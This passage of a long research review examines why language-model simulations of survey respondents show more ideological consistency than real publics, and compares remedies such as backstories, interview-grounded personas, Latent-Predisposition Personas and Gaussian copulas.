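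An experiment on news headlines is harder to reconcile with the other findings. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, had models play 522 Americans who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Real people rated headlines that favored their own side about half a point higher than those that favored the other side. This gap was 0.86 times as large for GPT-5.2, 0.36 times as large for Google's Gemma 2, and absent for Llama 3.2, the smallest model tested. By contrast, all three models in Bang and colleagues' study exaggerated the differences between the parties.

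A simulator can reproduce the gap between two parties' average ratings and still get constraint wrong, because correlations also depend on how much people within each party vary. If the averages differ by 0.5 points and ratings within each party have a standard deviation of 2.5, party explains about 1% of the variation. If a simulator reduces the gap to 0.43 and the standard deviation to 1, party explains more than 4%. Hoq and Weninger set the temperature to zero, which removes one source of variation within parties, and they compared average ratings rather than correlations between ratings of different headlines.

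Still, their result counts against the claim that language models always exaggerate partisan differences. Llama 3.2 ignored party but greatly overreacted to labels that gave an AI system's assessment of each headline. The task may also matter, because a headline's accuracy is partly a factual question, and a model may rely more on facts learned in training than on the respondent's party. Testing the same model and personas on both headlines and policy questions would show whether the task explains the difference.

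## Why would a model make people more consistent than they are?

Correcting for noise in people's answers reduces the excess consistency but doesn't remove it, so the models must produce the rest. At least seven explanations are possible, and several could be true at once.

Researchers have run experiments relevant to five of the seven explanations. They have measured how uniform models' answers are within demographic groups, compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, asked models to play people with unusual combinations of traits, altered models' internal activity, and varied how many answers a model gives per request. Only the last kind of experiment measured correlations between simulated people's answers. The other two explanations, that a party label stands in for the whole person and that politically engaged people write most political text, are plausible,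 but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

### The party label as a summary

A basic persona prompt may include the fact that someone is a strong Republican, but not where that person disagrees with the party. The model may therefore give every strong Republican the answers of a typical one.

Missing details can't cause the excess on their own, though. Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.20 in a real public, with 0.16 of that due to party and the rest to religion. A model that is given only each person's party, matches the real percentages for each party's answers and answers each question separately will produce a correlation of 0.16. That is slightly too low, because the model wasn't given religion. To make people too consistent, a model must also exaggerate how much the answers of different kinds of people differ.

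In Bang and colleagues' simulations, Qwen and Gemma answered each question separately, so the excess consistency must come from the description of the person having too large an effect on each answer. The label that has this effect doesn't have to be a party, since Suchecki and Florès found excess correlation with prompts that mentioned neither party nor ideology.

A direct test would remove party from a set of personas, then put it back with Democrats and Republicans swapped, changing nothing else. If the model uses party as a summary of a person's views, removing it should sharply reduce the correlation between answers on different issues. Swapping it should reverse answers on most partisan issues, even when the rest of the description fits the original party.

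### The most expected answer

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, give a reason why a model would assign everyone in a group the same answer. "Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection. Suppose a share p₁ of a group holds the most common belief, p₂ the next most common, and so on, and the model gives those answers with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. Then

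chance of matching a random member = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

The chance that a model's answer matches a random group member's can't exceed p₁, the share of the group that gives the most common answer, and it reaches p₁ when the model always gives that answer. In a group that splits 70 to 30, a model that reproduces the split matches a random member 58% of the time, while one that always gives the majority answer matches 70% of the time. If a model always gave each party's majority answer in the two-party example, every simulated member of one party would say yes to both questions and every simulated member of the other would say no to both, so the correlation would be 1.

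The argument assumes training that rewards matches, but a language model's basic training penalizes it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. For the group that splits 70 to 30, the penalty averages 0.61 if the model assigns probabilities of 70% and 30%, but 0.93 if it assigns 95% and 5%. Basic training therefore discourages the exaggeration that Li and colleagues want to explain. Their argument fits better with later training that rewards a single preferred answer, or with a temperature of zero.

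In one study, researchers tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on questions about abortion and unauthorized immigrants, using 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion. On abortion, GPT-4 gave one answer a probability above 95% for about 80% of the combinations. In a survey of real people, more than 95% of respondents gave the same answer in only about 40% of the corresponding groups. On immigration, the figures were nearly 100% for GPT-4 and 30% for the survey groups. The true gap is probably larger, because the survey had only about 16 respondents per group on average, and a group with one member is always unanimous.

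One result also shows how much a single trait can matter. When the personas specified sex, race and education, GPT-4's dominant answer was that abortion should always be available. When they also specified religion, the dominant answer was that abortion should be allowed only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life. Dividing a real public more finely can't change its overall opinion. But the personas left out party, so the study doesn't test the effect of a party label. All the models were also assistants, so the study can't show which stage of training made the answers so uniform.

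### Training to be an assistant

Developers usually build an assistant in two stages. Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base model, which continues a passage as one of the many people who wrote that text might have. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Kang (2026) argues in *User Simulation via Language Models* that post-training suppresses the breadth and ambiguity of real people's behavior. On this view, much of the reported failure of simulated people comes from asking an assistant to play them.

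The most relevant comparison is in *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which tested three base models and their post-trained versions. The models answered 59 economic questions as members of six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and the very conservative, and another model sorted the free-text answers into the survey's categories. Differences between pairs of groups averaged about 70% of their real size in the base models and slightly more than twice their real size in the post-trained models.

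These ratios would greatly affect constraint. In the two-party example, the parties are 40 points apart and the correlation is 0.16. If the gap shrank to 70% of its size, the correlation would fall to 0.08, and if the gap doubled, it would rise to 0.64. Base models might therefore make people too inconsistent. But Grief-Albert and colleagues didn't measure cross-issue correlations, and they prompted the two kinds of model differently. The base models continued an interview transcript, while the assistants were told to play someone.

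Post-training could exaggerate party differences just by making the model more certain of each answer. Suppose it has the same effect as raising every probability to the power of 3.5 and rescaling them to sum to 1. A 70% chance of saying yes becomes 95%, and a 30% chance becomes 5%, which matches the exaggerated public in the two-party example. But if 90% of one party and 70% of the other say yes, those figures become almost 100% and 95%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. Added certainty alone therefore exaggerates the difference between parties when their majorities disagree, and can reduce it when they agree. A model that stereotypes the parties should exaggerate the difference in both cases.

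Grief-Albert and colleagues give added certainty as the simpler explanation. They also suggest that an assistant may be playing a character who is playing the respondent, and that this extra layer reduces variety. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and its successive post-trained versions descriptions of real people from twelve countries, then compared the spread of the models' answers within each country with the human spread. The base model's spread was 1.22 times the human value. It fell to 0.59 times after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learned from example instructions and responses, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Two later stages changed the spread only slightly, to 0.64 and then 0.60.

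The wide spread in the base model's answers may not reflect realistic variety. Ziaei set the temperature to zero, so every difference between answers came from the prompts, and the base model may have reacted to incidental details in them. It also received its prompts in a different format. Still, *SimBench* (2025) found a similar contrast across many questions. Base models were more accurate on questions that divided people than on questions they agreed on, while the reverse was true of post-trained models.

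Post-training is the best-tested explanation for reduced variety and exaggerated differences between groups. To test whether it also causes excess ideological consistency, researchers would need to give the same personas, in the same format, to models that differ only in post-training, sample their responses at random, and compare how strongly the answers correlate across issues.

### Who writes about politics

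People who follow politics closely presumably write much of the political text that models learn from, and their opinions are more ideologically consistent than other people's. A model trained on their writing might learn what politically active Republicans think and attribute those views to all Republicans. Li and colleagues describe a broader version of this idea, in which training text is a biased sample because some people have more opportunity to publish their opinions than others.

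Suchecki and Florès's European simulation included far too few people with little interest in politics, which indirectly supports this explanation. But a model could learn to leave such people out from post-training as easily as from the original training text.

Lauderdale and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much this could explain. In their model, two typical opinions correlate at 0.14 in the whole public and at 0.23 among people with above-average political knowledge. Simulating only the knowledgeable half would multiply the correlation by about 1.6, near the bottom of the range Bang and colleagues found. GPT-6.1-Sol's correlations were about 3.4 times the human value, even after a correction for noise. To explain a gap that large, the model would have to make ordinary people nearly as ideological as state legislators, whose opinions were about 3.7 times as ideological as citizens'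 on the same issues.

Two of Grief-Albert and colleagues' results suggest that training text is not the main cause. Base models learn from the same kind of text, yet they made the groups too similar. And when the researchers asked the larger post-trained Olmo model to estimate a group's percentages directly, its average error was 0.185, compared with 0.427 when it played the group's members. If the text had badly distorted the model's picture of these groups, the estimates should have been poor too.

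Neither result is decisive. A base model might have learned an exaggerated picture of Republicans but fail to apply it fully when a prompt describes someone as a Republican. An assistant might estimate percentages well because its training data included published polls. A cleaner test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on political text by more engaged writers and the other on political text by less engaged writers, then have both simulate the same public.

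### People whose traits rarely go together

Models also have trouble playing people with unusual combinations of traits. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data, such as a political liberal who wants higher military spending. Such people are common. In one survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

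Liu and colleagues gave seven models a stance, usually with a demographic label, and had them write statements that a person fitting that description would make. GPT-4 classified each statement as supporting the assigned stance or the opposite one. The table shows the percentage that supported the assigned stance.

| Topic | Stance with no label | Label that fits the stance | Label that clashes with it |
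|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

A fitting label made almost no difference, but a clashing one led the models to write more statements for the wrong side. The average gap between fitting and clashing labels was 9.7 percentage points. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which followed its instructions best, fell from 100% to 83.5% on political personas. Liu and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that models overgeneralize from the label because most people in a group do hold its typical views.

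This problem seems too small to produce most of the excess. If a prompt stated every person's real position in the two-party example, and the model followed it as often as these models did on politics, about 72% of one party and 28% of the other would say yes, instead of 70% and 30%. The correlation would rise only from 0.16 to 0.19. But basic persona prompts don't state positions so clearly, and a model may make more errors when it has to infer what a conservative Democrat thinks about a new issue.

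In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in seven commercial models newer than those Liu and colleagues used. Their prompts described people at the extremes of both economic and social opinion. On scales from 0 to 100, all seven models came 6 to 13 points closer to the requested position for the familiar combinations (left-wing and progressive, or right-wing and traditional) than for the other two. The prompts described ideologies in detail instead of pairing a demographic label with one unusual stance, so this isn't a replication. The questionnaire may also have linked the two scales, which would make the unusual combinations harder for any respondent to reach.

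In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) also argue that models fall back on generic answers when someone's views are unusual. Their headline accuracy figures combine usual and unusual stances, so they don't measure this problem separately. A model may even refuse to play a persona, as *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found with some whose traits seemed contradictory. If researchers leave those personas out, the simulated public will lack some of the people who make a real public less consistent.

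Researchers could test whether models exaggerate in general or simulate unusual combinations of traits poorly by comparing errors on personas whose traits usually go together with errors on personas whose traits clash. General exaggeration would push both kinds of persona toward the extremes, while trouble with unusual combinations would mainly affect those with clashing traits.

### A left-right direction inside the model

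A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. If a label such as "Republican" shifts these numbers in one direction, and the model uses that direction when it answers questions about taxes, guns and abortion, all three answers will move together. This could explain why simulated publics lack some of the secondary dimensions found in real opinion.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for such a direction in three small models. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians and recorded its activations. They then trained probes, which are simple formulas that use a weighted sum of activations, to predict each politician's left-right score based on votes in Congress. For politicians left out of its training, the best probe in each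 model made predictions that had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the actual scores. More flexible formulas did little or no better. Without further training, the probes also predicted the political slant of news outlets, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80.

The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of the probes' directions to the activations while the models wrote statements on nine issues. Steering in the conservative direction made the text more conservative on average for every issue, most reliably for immigration and abortion. The strength of the steering correlated with the slant of the text at 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models.

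This experiment shows that one set of directions can influence opinions on many issues, but not that the models have only one political dimension. Kim and colleagues trained the probes to predict a single left-right score, so the probes could find only a left-right pattern, and American politicians differ mostly along that line. They also didn't simulate ordinary respondents or measure correlations between the respondents' answers.

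Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a similar direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one, the probe scored the Republican tweet as more Republican 94.5% of the time. But removing this direction didn't reliably make the model neutral. The model still continued "Medicare for All would" with a conservative argument about patient care. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several dimensions and that the probe found the main one. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, likewise warn that studying a model's politics along a single axis can confuse different concepts.

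A shared direction would help explain a result from Bućan and colleagues. Some of their prompts gave a person's views on economics and government authority but didn't mention social tradition. The right-wing authoritarian persona still moved all seven models to the traditional side of the social scale, while the other three personas left them on the progressive side. Real right-wing authoritarians are probably more traditional than average too, so we would need a comparison with people to show that the models exaggerated the tendency.

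The most direct test would be to remove the left-right direction while a model simulates a survey, and to remove a random direction as a control. If the left-right direction causes the excess consistency, removing it should lower the correlation between economic and moral opinions while mostly preserving the correlations within each topic.

### Earlier answers in the same conversation

When a model answers several questions in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of the input for later ones. A simulated person who has just opposed gun control looks more like a typical conservative, so the model becomes more likely to give conservative answers to later questions.

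It is realistic for earlier answers in the same text to have some influence on later ones, and this causes excess consistency only when the model gives the earlier answers too much weight. Suppose the prompt doesn't state a party, and a simulated person from the two-party example says yes to the first question. There is a 70% chance that the person belongs to the yes-leaning party, so the chance of another yes should be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. A model that used this probability would reproduce the real correlation of 0.16. If it instead repeated the first answer, whether yes or no, 90% of the time, the correlation would be 0.8.

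Robinson found a larger excess when a model simulated ten people in one request, but that doesn't show how strongly a simulated person's own answers affect one another. Earlier answers also can't explain the excess in models that answered each question separately.

Researchers could easily test whether a model's earlier answers make later ones more consistent with them. They could give one model the same personas in two conditions, asking the questions separately in one and together, in random order, in the other. If earlier answers have this effect, the correlations between answers should be higher when the questions are asked together. A given question should also get more typically partisan answers near the end of the survey than at the start.

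## Can simulated people be made less uniform without becoming random?

Researchers have tried to make simulated people's opinions less ideologically consistent by sampling at a higher temperature, telling models to avoid stereotypes, writing life stories and interviewing real people for hours. Most of these methods lower the cross-issue correlation, but that alone doesn't prove that the simulation is more realistic, because random answers lower it too.

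In the exaggerated public from the two-party example, 95% of one party and 5% of the other say yes to each question, and the answers correlate at 0.81. If these people hold fixed opinions but a coin toss replaces five in nine of their answers, the share saying yes becomes 70% in one party and 30% in the other, and the correlation drops to 0.16. The public now matches the realistic one on toplines, party share of variance and variety within each party. But if the pollster repeats the survey ten days later with new coin tosses, only 60% of answers will be the same, and the test-retest reliability will be 0.20.

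If each coin were instead tossed only once and the person kept the resulting opinion permanently, the correlation would still be 0.16, but the reliability would be 1. Real people fall between these extremes, so a fix has to lower the correlation while keeping each simulated person's answers about as stable as a real person's.

### Temperature, instructions and backstories

Bang and colleagues tested the most common remedies and measured both correlation and reliability. One raises the temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities. Another tells the model that real people often hold mixed views and to answer as an individual rather than a typical group member. Two more add a first-person backstory, one in the style of Argyle and colleagues and the other a short life story that avoids political issues.

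The table shows the results for Qwen on the survey of online workers, after the researchers adjusted the answers within each party to match real percentages. All figures are multiples of the value for real people. For the last column, they sharpened the model's probabilities until its simulated people were about as reliable as real ones.

| Method | Cross-issue correlation | Test-retest reliability | Cross-issue correlation after sharpening |
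|---|---|---|---|
| Basic persona prompt | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.66 |
| Higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.66 |
| Instruction to answer as an individual | 1.06 | 0.44 | 1.59 |
| Backstory in Argyle and colleagues' style | 0.86 | 0.33 | 1.86 |
| Life story | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.65 |

With life stories, the correlation between simulated people's opinions nearly matched that of real people, but the simulated people were less than half as reliable. Once sharpening made their answers steady, their opinions were as tightly connected as with the basic prompt. (The figure for higher temperature is the same as for the basic prompt because sharpening reverses the change in temperature.) Another proposal, weighting some simulated people more heavily so that the toplines match, left the correlation almost unchanged at 1.23.

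The remedies worked slightly better on Gemma, whose answers were steadier to begin with. The instruction reduced the correlation from 2.03 to 1.72 times the human value, and it was still 1.73 after sharpening. The improvement was real, but most of the excess remained.

Before any adjustment, the instruction lowered the cross-issue correlation by at most about 15%, and it made members of the same party more alike in every model and survey. It also narrowed the gap between the parties, so the models may have moved everyone toward similar moderate answers instead of giving different people different exceptions.

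Instructions also failed in a study of opinions about work. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, simulated Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their performance, their engagement and changes at their workplace. They told six models to use the whole answer scale, vary naturally and avoid being too agreeable or consistent. The standard deviation of a simulated person's answers rose from 0.82 to 0.99 points, closer to the human value of 1.19. But the match between simulated and human correlations didn't improve: it was 0.68 before and 0.66 after. Showing the models three real employees' complete answers made almost no difference. In a separate test, changing the temperature had no effect on overall realism distinguishable from chance, though two of the five models ignored the setting.

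### Letting the model invent the person

*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) introduced Anthology, a method that starts from life stories rather than demographic labels. A model writes many stories in response to "Tell me about yourself", and the researchers estimate each narrator's demographic traits. They then match each real respondent to a suitable story, and the model answers the survey as that narrator. When the researchers compared the correlations between questions with those in human answers, some differences remained.

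In Bang and colleagues' tests on Qwen, Anthology overcorrected. Cross-issue correlation fell to 0.66 times the human value, and reliability was only 0.59 times. These results may understate what the method can do, because Moon and colleagues used base models to write the stories, while Bang and colleagues had to use assistants. The assistants described themselves as AIs until the researchers asked for the voice of a random American adult. On Gemma, without any adjustment to real percentages, Anthology also matched Bang and colleagues' own method at human-level reliability.

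Details that a model invents can also shift a whole simulated public in one direction. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six models to generate about a million personas, starting from real combinations of age, sex, race and state in census data. The models first added facts such as occupation and income, then subjective traits such as political views and hobbies. In a separate version, a model wrote a free-form description of the person.

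As the models wrote more of each persona, the simulated public moved further left. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas' descriptions and cast their votes, the Democratic candidate won every state in the 2024 presidential election. The personas based only on census data came closest to the real result. The same shift appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, and on questions outside politics, such as whether to pay more for an environmentally friendly car. These tests compared overall results and didn't measure how answers to different questions correlate. They still give a reason for caution about model-written backstories, because personas with different life stories can vote very similarly.

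### Asking real people about themselves

Researchers can give the model a real person's opinions instead of inventing details. Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave each persona a single belief, which brought its opinions closer to people's on related topics but not on unrelated ones. Their test compared the personas' opinions with people's, so it doesn't show whether the simulated answers were too strongly correlated.

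*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a much richer version of this approach. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers then simulated every participant from several kinds of information, always withholding the answers the model had to predict. They have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5.

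They also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, by training it further on other participants' answers to the same questions. The table shows accuracy on 150 questions and two measures of constraint calculated from the 72 questions with ordered answers.

| Information about the person | Answers matching the person's | Average correlation between answers | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|
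| Real people, asked again after two weeks | 79.5% | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Demographic traits, party and ideology | 60.4% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Short paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Traits, party and ideology, with fine-tuning | 62.2% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
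| Interview and other survey answers, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.19 | 0.21 |

(The correlations and component shares for real people come from the first survey.)

Rich information reduced the excess correlation by about 60% and greatly improved accuracy for individuals. Most of the benefit didn't require the full two-hour interview, since accuracy was still 67.1% with a random 80% of it removed.

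The table also shows two cases where correlations were low even though the model had little information about the person. Simulations based on a short paragraph had the weakest correlations, but they were no more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer, which is correct 59.3% of the time. Park and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to noise. Fine-tuning with only demographic traits, party and ideology cut the average correlation to 0.21, as low as prompting with interviews and surveys combined, but raised accuracy by less than two points.

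Part of the remaining excess arises because simulated people repeat their answers more reliably than real people do. When the researchers ran the interview-based simulations twice, the answers matched 96% of the time, whereas the people being simulated repeated their own answers 80% of the time. The correlations in the simulated answers were 2.01 times as strong as those in the human answers before correcting both for noise, and 1.43 times as strong afterwards.

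Some of the excess consistency also comes from making a best guess for each person, whatever kind of model is used. Park and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees, which involve no language model, to predict each answer from the person's other survey answers and demographic traits. The predictions were 72.6% accurate, and the correlations between predicted answers were 1.45 times as strong as those between people's real answers. Best guesses strengthen correlations because they leave out the variation that the available information can't predict. The language model prompted with interviews and surveys had a ratio of 1.74, only about 1.2 times that of the trees.

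The trees had to be trained on about 840 people's answers to each question, while the prompted model needed none. But the prompted model was often predicting survey answers from other answers in the same survey, and people had directly stated the answers to about one question in ten in their interviews. The model might do worse on subjects that neither the survey nor the interviews covered. Three of the researchers co-founded a company that simulates human behavior.

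Fine-tuning on survey data doesn't always target the connections between opinions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), for example, trained models to predict the distribution of answers to each survey question, not how one person's answers to different questions are related. Shi and Haupt's simulated philosophers became less varied after training on real philosophers' answers, so data from real people doesn't always solve the problem.

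### Giving each person lasting departures from the party line

Bang and colleagues' own method, Latent-Predisposition Personas, gives each simulated person traits that stay the same from one answer to the next. It starts with the basic persona prompt and adds five steps.

The method randomly assigns each simulated person a level of political engagement. On average, 25% follow politics closely, 35% somewhat and 40% rarely. The prompt describes highly engaged people as holding opinions that form a consistent outlook, and unengaged people as forming opinions issue by issue.

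**Value priorities.** Each person then gets a random rating of "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important for each of six values: tradition, thinking for oneself, security, helping people close to them, achievement and fairness to everyone. These values can connect opinions on different issues in ways that cut across party lines.

**Party-relative deviations.** For each topic, such as taxes or climate, the method draws a random number z from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prompt describes the person's views as

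- about the same as those of people who share their politics, if |z| is below 0.4k
- somewhat more liberal or conservative, if |z| is between 0.4k and 1.2k
- noticeably more liberal or conservative, if |z| is above 1.2k

with the sign of z setting the direction. The value of k depends on engagement. It is 0.6 for people who rarely follow politics, so on an average topic 19% of them agree with their own side, 34% differ somewhat and 47% differ noticeably. For moderately engaged people k is 1.6, and the shares are 48%, 47% and 5%. Highly engaged people have no stated deviations. This follows Converse's finding that constraint is concentrated among people who pay attention, but it gives the others lasting opinions of their own rather than non-attitudes.

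The method then sharpens the model's answer probabilities with a power of about 6.7, which turns a 60% chance of supporting a policy into 94%.

**Calibration.** Finally, the method adjusts the answers so that their percentages match the real ones, either overall or, in the main tests, within each party. It keeps the simulated people in the same order on each question.

Like a coin toss whose result each person keeps, the added traits give simulated people lasting individual differences. For example, members of the same party can differ on taxes without their views on climate also shifting.

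### What the method achieves

The clearest improvement is in how often simulated people change sides. When real people answered the policy questions twice, ten days apart, 8.1% of their answers moved from one side of the scale to the other. With Qwen, the figure was 7.4% for Latent-Predisposition Personas and 14.9% to 18.1% for the other methods, so a panel simulated with the other methods would show about twice as much opinion change as a real one. With Gemma, Latent-Predisposition Personas made simulated people too stable, and only 0.4% of their answers changed sides.

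Bang and colleagues measured how far the simulated correlations between opinions were from the human ones by taking the difference for every pair of questions, then the square root of the sum of the squared differences. With Qwen, the new method's error was 1.68 in the survey of online workers. The other methods' errors ranged from 1.46 to 1.87, so some did slightly better, but their simulated people were much less reliable.

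The fairer comparison holds reliability constant. The researchers varied the sharpening and temperature for each method, measured how the error changed with reliability, and compared the methods at 90% of human reliability. The table converts their results into a typical error per pair of questions, so that surveys of different lengths can be compared. For example, the first survey has 14 questions, which make 91 pairs, so the new method's total error of 1.65 becomes 1.65/√91, or 0.17.

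| Survey | Model | Latent-Predisposition Personas | Best other method | Two groups of real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions, online workers | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Policy questions, online workers | Gemma | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| General Social Survey | Qwen | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| General Social Survey | Gemma | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Federal spending | Qwen | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
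| Federal spending | Gemma | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The new method had the lowest error in all six comparisons. The researchers repeated each comparison on 200 random halves of the respondents, and the method beat all its rivals at least 95% of the time in five of the six. On federal spending with Gemma, it beat them all only 76% of the time, so that advantage could be due to chance. In many cases, a rival method couldn't reach 90% of human reliability with any amount of sharpening, because matching the real percentages put noise back into its answers.

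The new method's errors were still roughly 1.3 to 2.2 times as large as the difference between two random groups of real people, which is 0.08 to 0.12 on a typical pair of questions. The method also reduced, but didn't fix, the simulated people's tendency to overreact to news. Reading a relevant news story moved real people's spending preferences by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 to 0.48 for the new personas, depending on the model and settings.

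### Which parts matter?

Bang and colleagues tested the method on the survey of online workers, removing one component at a time. The deviations were mainly responsible for lowering the correlations between issues. Without them, the cross-issue correlation rose from 1.10 to 1.44 times the human value for Qwen, and from 1.30 to 1.82 for Gemma. Without sharpening, Qwen's reliability fell from 0.95 to 0.54 of the human level. Replacing the added traits with irrelevant ones, such as hobbies and daily routines, raised Qwen's total error from 1.68 to 2.10, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the gain.

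The evidence for the other two components is weaker. Value priorities reduced the error for Qwen but increased it for Gemma. Giving everyone the same tendency to deviate, regardless of engagement, slightly reduced the error on this survey. But on federal spending, it lowered Qwen's cross-issue correlation to 0.58 times the human value, compared with 0.91 when the tendency depended on engagement. The surveys didn't measure political interest directly, so the researchers couldn't check whether the people simulated as consistent were the ones who should have been.

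It also isn't clear how much the language model contributes to the repair. In one test, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and shifted the basic persona's answer probabilities by the same random deviations. At 90% of human reliability, this worked nearly as well as the full method for Qwen (a total error of 1.74 versus 1.65) but barely helped for Gemma (2.46 versus 1.70).

The method depends on naming every topic in advance. When the prompts stated deviations from the party on climate, banks and infrastructure but not on veterans' care or taxes, the correlations involving the last two were 1.53 times the human value, almost the same as with a basic prompt. The stated deviations apparently didn't carry over to other issues. If a researcher added an unplanned question to the survey, the simulated answers would therefore probably follow the party line as usual.

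The results were also weaker for GPT-6.1-Sol, the only frontier commercial model in the study. When the researchers matched only the toplines, the new method reduced the total error from 3.91 to 2.47. When they matched the results within each party, its error was 2.22, higher than the 1.91 from simply instructing the model to answer as an individual. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each deviation to every question on a topic, whereas a real person who is unusually conservative on climate may still favor one of the proposed climate policies. This made the model's answers within topics 2.05 times as correlated as real people's. The researchers also couldn't sharpen this model's answers, but they were already at least as steady as real people's.

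### A public without a language model

A simple statistical model can produce a realistic simulated population without using a language model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared 37 language models with a Gaussian copula, which learns from real people how common each answer is and how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlate. To create a person, it draws a set of random numbers with those correlations and converts each number into an answer. If 20% of real people chose the lowest option on a question, the lowest 20% of the numbers drawn for that question become that option.

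The researchers fitted the copula to answers from 163 of the 263 employees and used it to generate answers for the other 100. The language models simulated the same 100 employees. The researchers scored each simulated group from 0 to 1 on a mix of measures, including the distribution of answers, the correlations between them and the differences between groups of employees. The copula scored 0.82 and the best language model 0.81. The 100 employees' real answers scored 0.89 against the full sample.

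The tie depends partly on how the score weights its components. When the score gave more weight to differences between groups and to the statistical path from attitudes through engagement to performance, the best language model led by 0.80 to 0.70. On correlations alone, the copula and the best language model for that measure both scored 0.81, compared with 0.92 for the real answers. The study covers one country and one subject, so it doesn't show that a copula would do as well on political opinions.

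A copula needs many real people's answers to every question in the survey, and it can't predict answers to a new one. Once a researcher has tuned the settings, Latent-Predisposition Personas need only published percentages. But where detailed survey data already exist, a language model is worth using for this purpose only if it outperforms the copula.

### Repairing a population or a person

Latent-Predisposition Personas can make a simulated public more realistic without making any simulated person more like the real person the prompt describes. One of Bang and colleagues' prompts describes a real respondent, a liberal man in his thirties who is a strong Democrat. It adds that he rarely follows politics, cares little about achievement and is noticeably more conservative on taxes than people who share his politics. All three additions came from a random number generator, so the real man might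 read the news every day and want higher taxes than other liberals do.

Making simulated people depart at random from their party's majority answer can make predictions about individuals worse, because always giving the majority answer matches more party members than randomly assigning answers in proportion to the party's real split.

Even without deliberate randomness, language models can produce varied answers that don't match the people being simulated. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared 31 models' responses to the statement "I don't like changes" with those of the 30 employees they simulated. The correlation between the models' answers and the matching employees' answers averaged only 0.05. The models' answers correlated much more strongly with how relevant employees had said the changes at work were to them, at an average of −0.72. Among the real employees, that correlation was only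 −0.14. The models treated finding the changes irrelevant as a sign of disliking change.

Simulating a particular person more accurately requires information about that person. Park and colleagues compared their richest simulations, which used interviews and survey answers, with ones based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party. When the two gave different answers, the richer simulation matched the real person 64% of the time and the demographic one only about a quarter of the time, so the richer simulation's departures from the stereotype were mostly correct. But the simulated answers were still too strongly correlated across the whole group, so making individual simulations more accurate doesn't automatically produce an accurate picture of the public.

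The two approaches could be combined by replacing the random deviations with ones that people report in an interview. Deviations on some topics don't seem to carry over to others, so the interview would have to cover every topic the simulated person will later be asked about.

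## What starting point does reflection on a person's values need?

Some AI researchers hope to use simulated people to work out idealized values, meaning what people would value after better information and reflection. An AI system that acts on whatever people say they want now may serve them badly, because people get facts wrong and overlook consequences. Careful reflection would catch some of these mistakes. It would be impractical to ask thousands of people to spend a month studying every decision an AI system has to make, but simulated people could finish in minutes.

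Whether this could work depends partly on what the simulation has to copy. Most accounts of reflection require more than a person's current opinions, which a survey might supply, and they disagree about what to do when those opinions conflict.

### Proposals to simulate reflection

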